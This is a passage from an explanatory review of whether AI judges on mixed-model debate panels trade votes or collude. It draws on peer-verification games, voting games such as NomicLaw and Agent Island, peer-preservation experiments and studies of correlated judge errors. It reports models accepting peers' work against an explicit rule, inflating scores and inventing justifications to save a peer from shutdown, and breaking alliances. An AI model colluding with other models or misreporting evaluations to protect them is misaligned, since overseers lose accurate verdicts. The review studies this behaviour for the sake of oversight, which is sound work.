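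The reward continued in all 90 of these runs, so the newcomer was receiving the same feedback that had taught the first pair to accept. The runs therefore do not show that an experienced colluder can get a newcomer from another family to collude without the reward, and the unrewarded same-model runs suggest that it cannot.

### A loose standard or a trade?

Two agents may accept each other's work because each has learned that a summary is good enough and applies that standard to whoever it is judging. The evidence fits this explanation better than reciprocal leniency, which looks similar but requires each judge to be lenient because the other is.

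The reward makes a trade unnecessary. At *p* = 0.87, accepting Bob's work raises Alice's expected reward by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points, whatever Bob does. In the repeated-game condition *d* ≥ *c*/*g*, this makes *c*, the reward lost by being lenient, negative, so Alice does better by being lenient even if the two never meet again. Alice can also gain from Bob's leniency, because both agents earn 10 points when Bob accepts correct work, but it doesn't need to offer anything in return.

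The experienced agents usually went on accepting a new partner's work even when the partner kept rejecting theirs. If they had been trading acceptances, they should have stopped. But this is weaker evidence against trading than it seems, because the agents may not have known about the rejections. In these runs Cahyono had stopped the verdict reviews along with the reward, and an agent normally learns from the review whether its partner judged it correctly.

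The runs with the reward on are more informative because the reviews continued. In these runs, experienced GPT-6-Luna agents accepted in 75% of their verdicts, while the newcomers of the same model paired with them accepted in 40%. For Gemini, the figures were 81% and 49%. The experienced agents were considerably more lenient than the newcomers, though the continuing reward also encouraged them to be.

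GPT-6-Luna's verdicts did not seem to depend on who its partner was. In one set of runs without the reward, Cahyono announced that Bob was a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes. The experienced agent accepted in 73% of its verdicts, the same rate as without the announcement, and none of its 146 stated reasons mentioned the replacement.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. Without the reward, experienced GPT-6-Luna agents accepted work from newcomers 73% of the time and from their former partners 88% of the time. For Gemini agents, the rates were 56% and 100%. A partly reciprocal agent might behave like this. But if the agents could not see the newcomers' verdicts, the difference probably arose from the chat, where a partner that still follows the rule may draw attention to the missing log.

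Cahyono also tested whether agents would return a favour, using ten GPT-6-Luna histories. Bob admitted that two tests had failed and added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." Alice accepted the wrong work in 2 of 27 cases. Agents that had not yet colluded, and agents with no memory, never accepted it. In another test, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. In all 60 answers, the colluding agents truthfully reported that the log had not arrived, even though they had accepted the work without it.

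In both tests, the favour was blatant, either approving work that was probably wrong or lying to an auditor. A debate judge could return a favour much less conspicuously by siding with its partner in a close call, and a model that refuses the blatant favour might still do this.

Similar leniency also appears when there is no exchange between agents. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct. Before some of the checks, the context contained a finished conversation in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The models then reported errors 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points less often than after an unrelated conversation of the same length, for every model and every wording of the instructions.

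The models had become more reluctant to report an error, with no detectable gain in telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. For two of the three models, it made almost no difference whether the earlier work was labeled as the model's own or another model's. Mazaheri and Mazaheri do not regard the change as harmful in itself, since most of the error reports they examined by hand were wrong. But the change shows that past checking can make a model more lenient even when it has no partner to reward or return a favor to.

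Games with an explicit choice between cooperating and defecting give similar results. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. In all five models, an agent's choice depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, although the margin was modest for Claude. A partner's cooperation still made an agent more likely to cooperate in every model except Qwen.

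Models also sometimes say that they are reciprocating. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, models, mostly Gemini and Claude, gave reciprocity as a reason when the same players met repeatedly, but not when they knew other players only by reputation. In the peer-verification game, 9 of Cahyono's 45 histories began with an explicit agreement. One Gemini agent proposed "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the one collusive episode that remained after PROVE's training, the agent had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine".

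Some agents therefore do make deals. But most of the histories began without one, and the behaviour usually continued after a new partner arrived who had made no deal. A loose standard that agents learned from feedback explains more of the behaviour than deals do.

### What carries over to a debate panel

Vote trading and a loose standard would lead to different verdicts in a debate. Suppose A is judging B and C, who both rely on unsupported figures. If A trades votes with B, it will overlook B's gap and penalise C's. If A has a loose standard, it will overlook both gaps, which largely cancels out because A still has to choose a winner. A loose standard helps whichever debater makes more unsupported claims, regardless of family. On a panel that scores each debater separately, it would raise everyone's scores.

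A loose standard can still produce bad verdicts. Rotation would not correct the standard, because it can only separate A from particular debaters, and A applies the same standard to every debate it judges.

Judges on a debate panel could also learn the wrong lesson, much as in the peer-verification game. An open question has no answer key, so organisers might give judges feedback on whether they voted with the majority. Suppose judges must disregard any figure without a source, and A is the only judge on its panels that does so. Whenever such a figure sways the other two, A is in the minority, and its correct application of the rule is marked as an error. If A keeps a record of this, it has the same reason to relax the rule as an agent whose every rejection is marked wrong. None of these experiments tested feedback based on the majority vote, but organisers could easily avoid giving it.

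It would also help to have judges start each debate without a record of earlier ones, as they do in Auto-Arena. Even without feedback, past verdicts can influence new ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models make yes-or-no judgements, either in a clean conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" judgements. The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large when the model was uncertain to begin with, as it is likely to be in close debates.

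*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that longer histories often trapped language-model agents in cycles of retaliation in social dilemmas. A judge that remembers an opponent's past votes might therefore punish that opponent instead of favouring it, which would distort verdicts just as much.

The 93.6% figure is very weak evidence of how often debate judges would trade favours, because accepting a partner's work in the peer-verification game usually earns points immediately. In the six-family tournament, A's vote for B earns A nothing unless B later votes for A. An experiment closer to the tournament would give agents points only when their partner accepted their work, and none for accurate verdicts. Leniency would then earn an agent nothing unless the partner returned it, so leniency only towards partners that accepted the agent's work would be good evidence of a trade. Neither Cahyono nor Luo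 and colleagues ran this experiment.

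## Voting experiments in groups of different models

The closest tests of vote trading are games in which different models compete for each other's votes. As on a debate panel, each voter chooses one competitor over the others.

### Returned votes in NomicLaw

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had groups of language models make laws for situations such as a self-driving car crash. In each round, every model proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which can be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points and a tie earns 5. A game lasts five rounds, and the models can see all earlier proposals, arguments, votes and scores.

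This lets models trade votes without a private agreement. To measure how often they return votes, Hota and Jokinen use a reciprocity index:

reciprocity index = votes returned / chances to return a vote

A model has a chance to return a vote when another model voted for its proposal in the previous round. Ten different open models (ones that anyone can download and run) played 24 games in mixed groups, and the index averaged 0.16. The index averaged 0.45 in same-model groups, where five copies of one model played together.

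A model that picked one of ten proposals at random would return any given vote 10% of the time. With five proposals it would do so 20% of the time, so group size explains part of the difference. The observed rates are still 1.6 times the random baseline in the mixed groups and 2.25 times in the same-model groups.

The baselines are rough, partly because models often voted for themselves, which most models in the mixed groups did in 15% to 33% of rounds. A model that votes for itself a quarter of the time and spreads its other votes evenly over nine rivals returns a given vote only 0.75/9 = 8% of the time. But self-votes could inflate the index. If a self-vote counts as support that the model can return to itself, a model that always votes for itself could score high without voting for anyone else. The published definition does not rule this out, and it would matter most in the same-model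 groups, where Llama 2 voted for itself 87% of the time.

Popular proposals can also distort measures of reciprocity. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 rounds in the mixed groups, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Suppose three models vote for DeepSeek-R1's proposal. If a vote for any of the three counts as reciprocating, a random vote succeeds 30% of the time. If each of the three votes counts as a separate chance to reciprocate, random voting scores 10%, and DeepSeek-R1 can return at most one of them. Hota and Jokinen describe DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2, the two most frequent winners, as highly reciprocal, but popularity alone could produce that result under the first way of counting.

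The mixed groups also included three Phi models, two Gemma models and two Llama models, so 5 of the 45 possible pairs came from the same family. If those 5 pairs returned votes at the same-model rate of 0.45 and the other 40 at the random rate of 0.10, the overall index would be about 0.14. Much of the excess over chance could therefore come from same-family pairs, where recusal already prevents it. Hota and Jokinen do not report the index for each pair.

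A better test would hide past votes from half the groups. Popularity, self-voting and shared taste would affect both halves, but models could vote for those that had voted for them only where they could see past votes. Without such a comparison, an index of 0.16 is consistent with either a little vote trading between families or none.

### A jury of eliminated players

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) had 49 models play 999 games based on the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven players, all different models with anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private conversation, makes a pitch to the whole group and votes privately to eliminate someone. The last two players then make a final pitch, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner.

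The final vote is fairly similar to a debate verdict, since two sides present their cases and jurors who can no longer win choose between them. The main difference is that the jurors have already spent several rounds negotiating with the finalists and voting against some of them.

Murphy tested whether jurors favoured finalists from their own provider, the company that developed them. The analysis covers only finals between two providers and treats each pairing of a juror with a finalist as one observation:

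*y* = α + β*s* + error

Here *y* is 1 if the juror voted for the finalist and 0 otherwise, and *s* is 1 if the juror and finalist share a provider. The baseline α differs by the finalist's provider because some providers' models were more popular overall. OpenAI finalists won about 61% of the votes of jurors from other providers, and xAI finalists about 41%. Without separate baselines, OpenAI jurors who voted for a generally popular OpenAI finalist would look biased.

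The coefficient β measures how much more likely a juror is to support a finalist when they share a provider. Across 3,601 observations, Murphy estimated it at 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 11.8. A second regression estimated the preference separately for each provider:

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from same-provider jurors (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
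| Google | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| All others | 3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |

Only the OpenAI estimate is clearly above zero. The Google and xAI intervals are wide enough to include both no preference and a preference as strong as OpenAI's. Anthropic's interval is narrower and makes a preference that strong unlikely.

The jurors did not know which models the finalists were, but may have recognised their style. They may also have liked the same kinds of pitches as their relatives, or formed alliances with them earlier in the game. The regression does not separate these explanations, so some of the 8.3 points could come from jurors returning favours.

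Recusal would remove this preference, but a Google juror could still vote for an OpenAI finalist as part of a deal between the two. Murphy's regression doesn't detect such deals, because it counts the Google juror's vote as ordinary support for OpenAI from outsiders.

If two families in the six-family tournament favoured each other by 8.3 percentage points, the effect on any one debate would be small. In an evenly matched debate, the other two judges split half the time, so this bias would raise the favoured debater's chance of winning by about 4 points. A guaranteed vote would raise it by 25 points.

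### Promises made, kept and broken

Players in Agent Island can make explicit deals in private conversations. In a sample game that Murphy excerpts, XTFR and ZJLW agree in the first round not to vote against each other. They renew the agreement in the third round, but XTFR votes ZJLW out in the fifth, when only three players remain. Also in the third round, QSZX says that it has a mutual agreement with PXBB and keeps to it, but PXBB votes against QSZX in that round and goes on to win the game.

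Secret ballots make such deals hard to enforce. QSZX knew that PXBB had also voted against it in the second round because PXBB had told it. NomicLaw instead has public votes and no private conversations. A debate league that published its judges' votes and let the models talk privately would make vote trading easier than either game does.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often models from different developers make, keep and break promises to each other. In *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, eight models chat in private pairs, vote secretly and face a final jury. Its published charts show how often each model betrays its chat partners and how often they betray it, but not which pairs of developers are involved. A betrayed partner may also never have been promised anything.

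Some messages in the logs clearly propose a trade. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash offered to vote against P8 if another player would praise its strategy to the jury. But lechmazur selected the published quotations because they were entertaining, so they don't show how common such offers are. *A Game of Bots*, a blog post about the same logs, doesn't show this either, because it samples 100 messages at random but then asks a language model to pick the scariest.

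*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing count. The researchers analysed 240 games of *Survivor* and a similar game, *Dead Last*, in which each player was a different model. A language model labelled statements in which players declared an alliance with a named player and statements in which they called for everyone to vote against a named player. The researchers then checked how the speaker voted next.

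Across all ten models combined, speakers spared the ally they had declared in about 92% of 796 cases. Random voting would have spared the ally 73% of the time, since most votes go to someone else. GPT-5-mini made 40% of these declarations and kept 98% of its own, while the other models each kept between 79% and 92% of theirs. Speakers also followed their own calls for a joint vote 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

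These alliances were probably often between models from different developers. The ten models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 33 of the 45 possible pairs crossed companies. But He and colleagues do not report the results by pair. They also check only the next vote, and a player that would have voted to eliminate someone else anyway may give up nothing by keeping its promise.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when it serves their interests. Its games last a single round, so a player that breaks a promise doesn't risk losing help later. The result is therefore compatible with the high rates of promise-keeping in *SocialGym*, where players usually had to face each other again.

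Evidence on whether models repay past behaviour is also mixed. In the repeated negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), voters accepted offers from proposers they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than offers from those they distrusted. All of these offers were better for the voter than no deal, so rejecting one meant giving up an immediate gain. But most of the distrusted offers came from a player the researchers had made adversarial, so this is better evidence of punishing bad conduct than of repaying votes. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and models made risky choices in pairs. People adjusted reciprocally to their partners, but the models showed no detectable reciprocity.

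The Agent Island logs are public and contain the private messages, votes and model names, so researchers could make the missing count:

1. Find every agreement in the private conversations, and record who promised what, for which round and with what exceptions. Two labellers should do this independently, because players sometimes disagree about what they promised.
2. Check each promise against the promiser's actual vote.
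3. Compare these votes with how the same player treated others it had talked to without making an agreement. Otherwise, promises that it would have kept by chance look like loyalty.
4. Report promises within and between developers separately.

The final votes could show whether jurors repay help. Researchers could add a term to Murphy's regression for whether the finalist had kept a promise to the juror, and estimate it only for jurors and finalists from different providers. They would need to compare kept promises with broken ones, rather than with no promise, because players may choose allies whose play they already respect. A large difference would be good evidence of favours that recusal does not prevent, although jurors might also see keeping promises as part of playing well.

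### Alliance games and panels told to judge on merit

Forming alliances is an intended part of *Survivor*, and the models may also be imitating the well-known television show. A debate judge that helped an ally would be disobeying its instructions, so the high rates of alliance in these games are weak evidence of how often judges would do this. The games do show that models can propose a voting deal in ordinary language, remember it and usually act on it.

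Instructions can strongly affect votes. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one Qwen model play three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. The representatives approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone. On each of the 83 offers that would have reduced a group's points, that group's representative voted no. A judge told to consider only the arguments might follow that instruction just as closely.

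But in Ali's games, following the instruction also earned the most points. In the peer-verification game, feedback rewarded agents for breaking an explicit rule, and most of the models eventually broke it. An instruction to judge on merit is therefore more likely to work if judging leniently brings no reward.

Trading may also be more likely in a long-running debate league than these games suggest. Murphy notes that the models receive no explicit reward for winning and might behave differently if more were at stake. In NomicLaw, the models lose their memory at the end of each game, so a favour must be returned within five rounds. Models with persistent memory could return it in a later debate that mattered more.

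A deal may also be hard to recognise from a judge's explanation. When XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW voted QSZX out of the sample game, all three said its pitch was the weakest by a consistent standard. But XTFR had agreed not to vote against PXBB or ZJLW unless they behaved badly. That left XTFR only two of its four possible targets, QSZX and FDDZ, so its claim to have judged everyone by the same standard was misleading, even if QSZX's pitch was the weaker of those two.

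## Scores that models give each other

Judges' support for one another can resemble a trade when a judge is lenient without expecting anything in return, or when several judges independently make the same mistake. A rule against trading would not prevent either. The best evidence comes from studies in which models grade each other's work.

### Marking a peer that faces shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that eight models from six developers sometimes protected another AI model from shutdown without being asked. The method closest to judging a debate was overstating how well the other model had performed.

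In the main scoring task, an evaluator model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain. It marks 20 answers by another agent, its peer, and reports the average. The company shuts down any agent that averages below a threshold, and the researchers built the answers so that an honest average falls below it. A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes three sets of answers:

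| Answers to mark | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and factual questions | 80 |
| Word associations, marked for creativity and diversity | 80 or 90 |
| Text associated with the colour red, standing in for harmful content | 80 or 90 |

In a second task, the evaluator reads a year of its peer's revenue and costs, then gives a grade from A to C. Based on the figures, the correct grade is a C, which leads to shutdown.

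A small change in the score can be enough to save the peer. In the first set, each answer is right or wrong and is worth 5 points. A peer with 15 right answers scores 75, so an evaluator can raise the score to 80 by marking one wrong answer as right.

Some models give generous scores regardless of the stakes, so the researchers also ran the tasks without the shutdown policy. They counted how often the evaluator inflated the result past the threshold with and without the policy, then took the difference. If this happened in 30% of runs with it and 20% without, they would attribute 10 percentage points to the threat of shutdown. The measure shows how often models inflate scores but not by how much, since a rise from 79 to 81 counts the same as one from 40 to 95.

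The evaluator also has a memory file about its peer. The file summarises 47 rounds of games that test trust and includes a trust score for the peer of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All eight models protected their peers in some way, even peers with a poor record, but they protected cooperative peers more.

Potter and colleagues report rates of up to 99%. Kahn (2026) links the near-total rates to behaviours other than score inflation, such as disabling the shutdown mechanism, so they should not be read as rates of score inflation. Kahn's news article, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, is based partly on an interview with the lead researcher, Dawn Song.

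The models also handled the scoring differently. Kahn describes notes they wrote on a scratch pad after researchers told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. On a debate panel, such a refusal would result in a missing vote instead of a biased one. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found a similar range in a smaller experiment on shutdown decisions, where four models split between overriding the instruction, refusing and complying fully.

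*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiments with five of the models, using 50 runs per condition. It confirmed that models favour their peers, especially after a good relationship, but did not confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals across the behaviours tested, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, possibly because the model behind the service had changed. The exact rate measured for any one model therefore does not reliably predict its later behaviour.

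### Is it loyalty, role-play or reluctance to do harm?

Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. The models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying safety training about harm too broadly, or they may have some real motive to preserve other models.

The replication swapped the AI peer for a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score, and kept the history of the relationship the same. Across the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This makes it less likely that the models have a special loyalty to other AIs. The result is consistent with a general reluctance to cause harm, but it does not show what causes the behaviour.

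An obvious objection is that the scenario is artificial. It presents the model with the relationship, the threshold and the shutdown, and a model trained on many stories about loyal machines may just continue the story. Kahn also cites Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped resisting their own shutdown when the prompt no longer stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also found other protective behaviour in software that companies use to run agents, but those tests did not include scoring.

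Song argues that the practical risk is the same whatever the cause. That is true for a company whose agents decide whether other agents stay in service. The cause matters more for a debate panel, because if models are acting out a story about saving a partner, they may not protect each other when the prompt mentions neither a partner nor a shutdown.

### Leniency with nothing in return

The evaluator gains nothing by saving its peer, which will never mark its work. The researchers chose trust games for the shared history so that the peer would seem irrelevant to the current task and to any future one. In repeated-game terms, there is no *g* to protect, so penalties for trading or fewer repeat meetings would not remove the motive. Organisers could instead avoid telling judges what happens to the loser. Potter and colleagues count only the extra inflation that appears under the shutdown policy,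 so hiding the policy should remove most of that inflation, unless the model guesses the consequences.

In a debate, a judge's general reluctance to harm other models would largely cancel out, as a loose standard does, because the judge still has to vote against one side. Different treatment of trusted and distrusted peers is more worrying. If judge A remembers debater B as cooperative and debater C as hostile, its leniency will favour B. This leniency rewards past behaviour, so a judge's memory of the debaters can be harmful even if the judge expects no future favours.

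By default, the evaluator and its peer belonged to the same family. For example, a Gemini model named "Gemini Agent 1" marked the work of "Gemini Agent 2". Recusal would already prevent one from judging the other. The follow-up includes a version that gives the peer another family's name, so that a Gemini model marks "Claude Agent 1" or "Llama Agent 1". Only the name changes, so this version can test how a model reacts to another family's name but not to its writing style. The default results are evidence of leniency within a family, and applying them to judges from other families requires assuming that the leniency extends across families.

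### Benchmarks in which models mark one another

The models in peer-scored benchmarks face no threat of shutdown, and many of the judges come from different families. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420 and mark every other model's answers from 1 to 10. This produced 55,440 marks (12 × 420 × 11), not counting the marks models gave themselves.

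The models marked the answers three times. In the main version, the researchers hid the authors' names and shuffled the answers. They then repeated the marking with names visible, and again with names hidden but the answers in a fixed order. A model's identity effect is

average mark with names visible − average mark with names hidden.

Showing judges the names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so judges do react to knowing who wrote an answer. But the identity effect is a poor way to detect favours between two models, because it averages over 11 judges. If one judge adds 2.2 points whenever it sees its partner's name and the other ten don't change their scores, the partner's average rises by only 2.2/11 = 0.2 points. Traded favours would be easier to see in the scores for each of the 132 combinations of judge and author.

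Small changes in presentation had effects of a similar size. The model in the first position scored 0.39 points higher when the order was fixed than when it was shuffled. Because each model kept the same position throughout the fixed version, the difference could be due to the model as well as its position.

Judges also differed in severity, and the models with the best marks tended to be the harshest judges (a correlation of −0.685). This could be strategic, because a judge that takes a point off every answer lowers each rival's average by 1/11, or 0.09 points, without changing its own. But stronger models may also notice more faults.

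Part of the correlation comes from excluding each model's marks for its own answers. A harsh judge lowers every model's average except its own, so it looks slightly better by comparison. A strong model marks every answer except its own strong ones, so it looks slightly harsher. If severity and quality were unrelated and varied equally between models, these two effects would produce a correlation of about −2/11, or −0.18. Most of the observed correlation remains unexplained, though the estimate is rough with only 12 models.

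A judge's severity also cancels out in a debate, unless organisers rank debaters by average score and different debaters face different panels. Harsh judges would then lower a debater's rank.

Despite these biases, peer marks tracked accuracy on questions with known answers. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with their average marks from peers and 0.538 with the marks they gave themselves. This supports excluding self-marks, at least where the answers are known. Margalit and colleagues also studied systematic bias, but did not test whether models would misreport scores strategically.

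### Relatives on the panel

*League of LLMs*, which found that OpenAI models gave each other higher scores, shows how the mix of models taking part can magnify a preference. *LLM-Crowdsourced* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that work, describes eight models that take turns setting a hard question and supplying a reference solution. The others answer, and each model then evaluates every answer except its own. On mathematics questions, the judges rank the answers.

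Three of the eight models came from OpenAI. When one of them wrote an answer, two of its seven judges were also OpenAI models, while Claude, Gemini and Qwen had no judges from their own companies. If each OpenAI judge placed the answer one rank higher than a judge from another company would, the answer's average rank would improve by 2/7. Because the judges rank the answers, moving one up also moves another down.

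The OpenAI result is consistent with OpenAI jurors' preference for OpenAI finalists in Agent Island. But here too, support from related models is evidence of bias only to the extent that it exceeds the support unrelated models gave the same answers. Recusal would remove both related models' votes whether or not they were biased.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used a mixed panel of judges much like the one in the six-family tournament. They inserted errors into 30 scientific papers, had AI systems review them, and asked three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whether each review had caught each error. Some of the reviewers came from the same three families as the judges, and the researchers tested whether this affected the judging.

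The voting figures limit how much it could have mattered. The three judges agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions and split two to one in the other 6.5%. Two of the three judges cast pivotal votes in every split, so the average judge had one in

6.5% × 2/3 = 4.3%

of decisions, compared with 50% in an evenly matched debate with independent judges. One judge had more power than this suggests. In uncertain cases, the Anthropic model decided again with the full paper in front of it, and these second decisions reversed 2.7% of all verdicts.

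Whether a review mentions a particular error is largely a matter of fact, so judges have little room to differ by taste. They would probably split more often over a debate about closing a city centre to cars, which would give a vote cast as a favour more chances to change the result. Near-unanimity is also weaker evidence that the judges are right than it seems, because judges who share a blind spot can make the same mistake.

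### How many independent votes a panel has

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured correlated error in nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli had labels from 100 people and counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

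The correlation φ between two models' errors is 1 if both models err on exactly the same items, and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance. Across all 36 pairs of models, φ averaged 0.391.

Effective sample size converts this into a number of independent votes. Suppose each of *k* judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The variance of the panel's average error is then

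σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*.

For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For Kohli's panel, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The average of the nine models fluctuates about as much as the average of two independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping:

| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
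| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

However large the panel, the number can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the 71.8% its best single member achieved. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

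Choosing judges from different families helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the resulting seven-judge panel had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Recusal by family removes the direct conflict of interest when a model judges its relatives, but the remaining judges may still make the same mistakes as one another.

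Weighting the judges by accuracy did not solve the problem either. Across four datasets, the stable methods that Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Kohli's test most similar to a debate used RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, but its judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44, which again left about two effective votes. The tasks were short and had known answers, and the panel included older models such as GPT-4o. Errors in judging long debates could be more or less correlated.

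### What this does to a panel of three

If three judges in the six-family tournament have the same correlation as on RewardBench, they provide 3/(1 + 2 × 0.44) = 1.6 effective votes. In the earlier example, each judge spots the better side 70% of the time, and an independent panel of three is right 78.4% of the time. A simple model of the correlation is that all three judges react to the same feature and vote alike in 44% of debates, and vote independently in the rest.

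The correlated panel is right

0.44 × 70% + 0.56 × 78.4% = 74.7%

of the time, so it keeps only a little over half of the improvement that three judges offer over one.

The effect on unanimous verdicts is larger. A 3–0 verdict is right 93% of the time if the judges are independent, but only 77% of the time with the shared reaction. Organisers who treat a 3–0 verdict as nearly certain would be badly overconfident, even though every judge followed the rules.

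### When shared error looks like collusion

Judges with correlated errors can look like a voting bloc. In Kohli's sentence task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 31.7% of items and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 32.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 10% of items, but the correlation of 0.603 between their errors implies that both were wrong on about 23%. They answered separately and had no favors to exchange. On a debate panel, the same two judges might repeatedly back the weaker side together, and an observer could easily suspect that they had agreed to do so.

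Some items are harder than others, which makes any two judges more likely to fail on them together. Kohli tested whether this explains the correlation between models' errors by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so this kind of difficulty explains little of the original correlation.

Shared taste could also look like reciprocal leniency. Suppose A and B both tend to open with a concrete example, and both find such openings persuasive. Each will then vote for the other more often than other judges do. Kohli's results make this kind of mutual support plausible but do not demonstrate it, because Kohli measured whether models make the same mistakes as judges, not whether they prefer each other's writing.

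Differences in how severely judges score can also look like collusion. If models A and B give everyone an average of 9 while the other judges give 7, A and B will exchange the highest marks in the tournament without favouring each other. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores corrects for this, but not for shared taste, which takes more careful statistical tests to distinguish from an exchange of favours.

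Correlated error makes a single guaranteed vote less valuable. With the correlation from RewardBench, a guaranteed vote from A would raise B's chance of winning an evenly matched debate by 14 percentage points, compared with 25 if the judges' errors were independent. B could gain more without a partner if it learned to trigger the judges' shared reaction in its own favour every time. It would then win 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 72% of evenly matched debates, a gain of 22 points.

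## Tacit cooperation without messages: coordination and pricing experiments

People can coordinate without messages by choosing whatever stands out. Suppose two people who cannot talk must each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time. People often do better because they choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100, and expect the other person to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

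Two people can match through a shared default, without either expecting anything of the other. If both always answer 7 out of habit, they will win the prize. On a debate panel, a judge acting from habit will carry on whatever the other judges do, while a judge acting on expectations about them may adapt.

### How often models choose alike

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people who had answered 28 multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In the "pick" version, participants chose any option. In the "coordinate" version, they earned points only if an unseen partner chose the same one. In a third version, they guessed a partner's choice.

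If a question has *k* options and *n* answers, of which *n*ⱼ are for option *j*, the coordination score is

*k* × Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The part after *k* is the chance that two answers drawn at random match. The score is about 1 if everyone chooses at random and *k* if everyone chooses the same option. The table shows average scores.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
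| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed little more than chance when they chose for themselves, and much more when they had to coordinate. The models already agreed strongly without a partner, and having to coordinate raised their scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared defaults, and little of it from predicting what a partner will do.

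Each model column combines models from one developer. Agreement was substantially lower when Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models. In the "pick" version, the pooled models still agreed more than people did, but people in Nottingham clearly did better when they had to guess or coordinate.

Even the pooled score overstates agreement between families, because it includes pairs from the same family. These would make up 35% of random pairs if the seven models in the pool contributed equally. Aharon and colleagues do not report a score for cross-family pairs alone, so their results show that mixing families weakens coordination but don't show how much remains. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which also includes a focal-point game, reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations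 of models, so a default that two families share this year may change with their next release.

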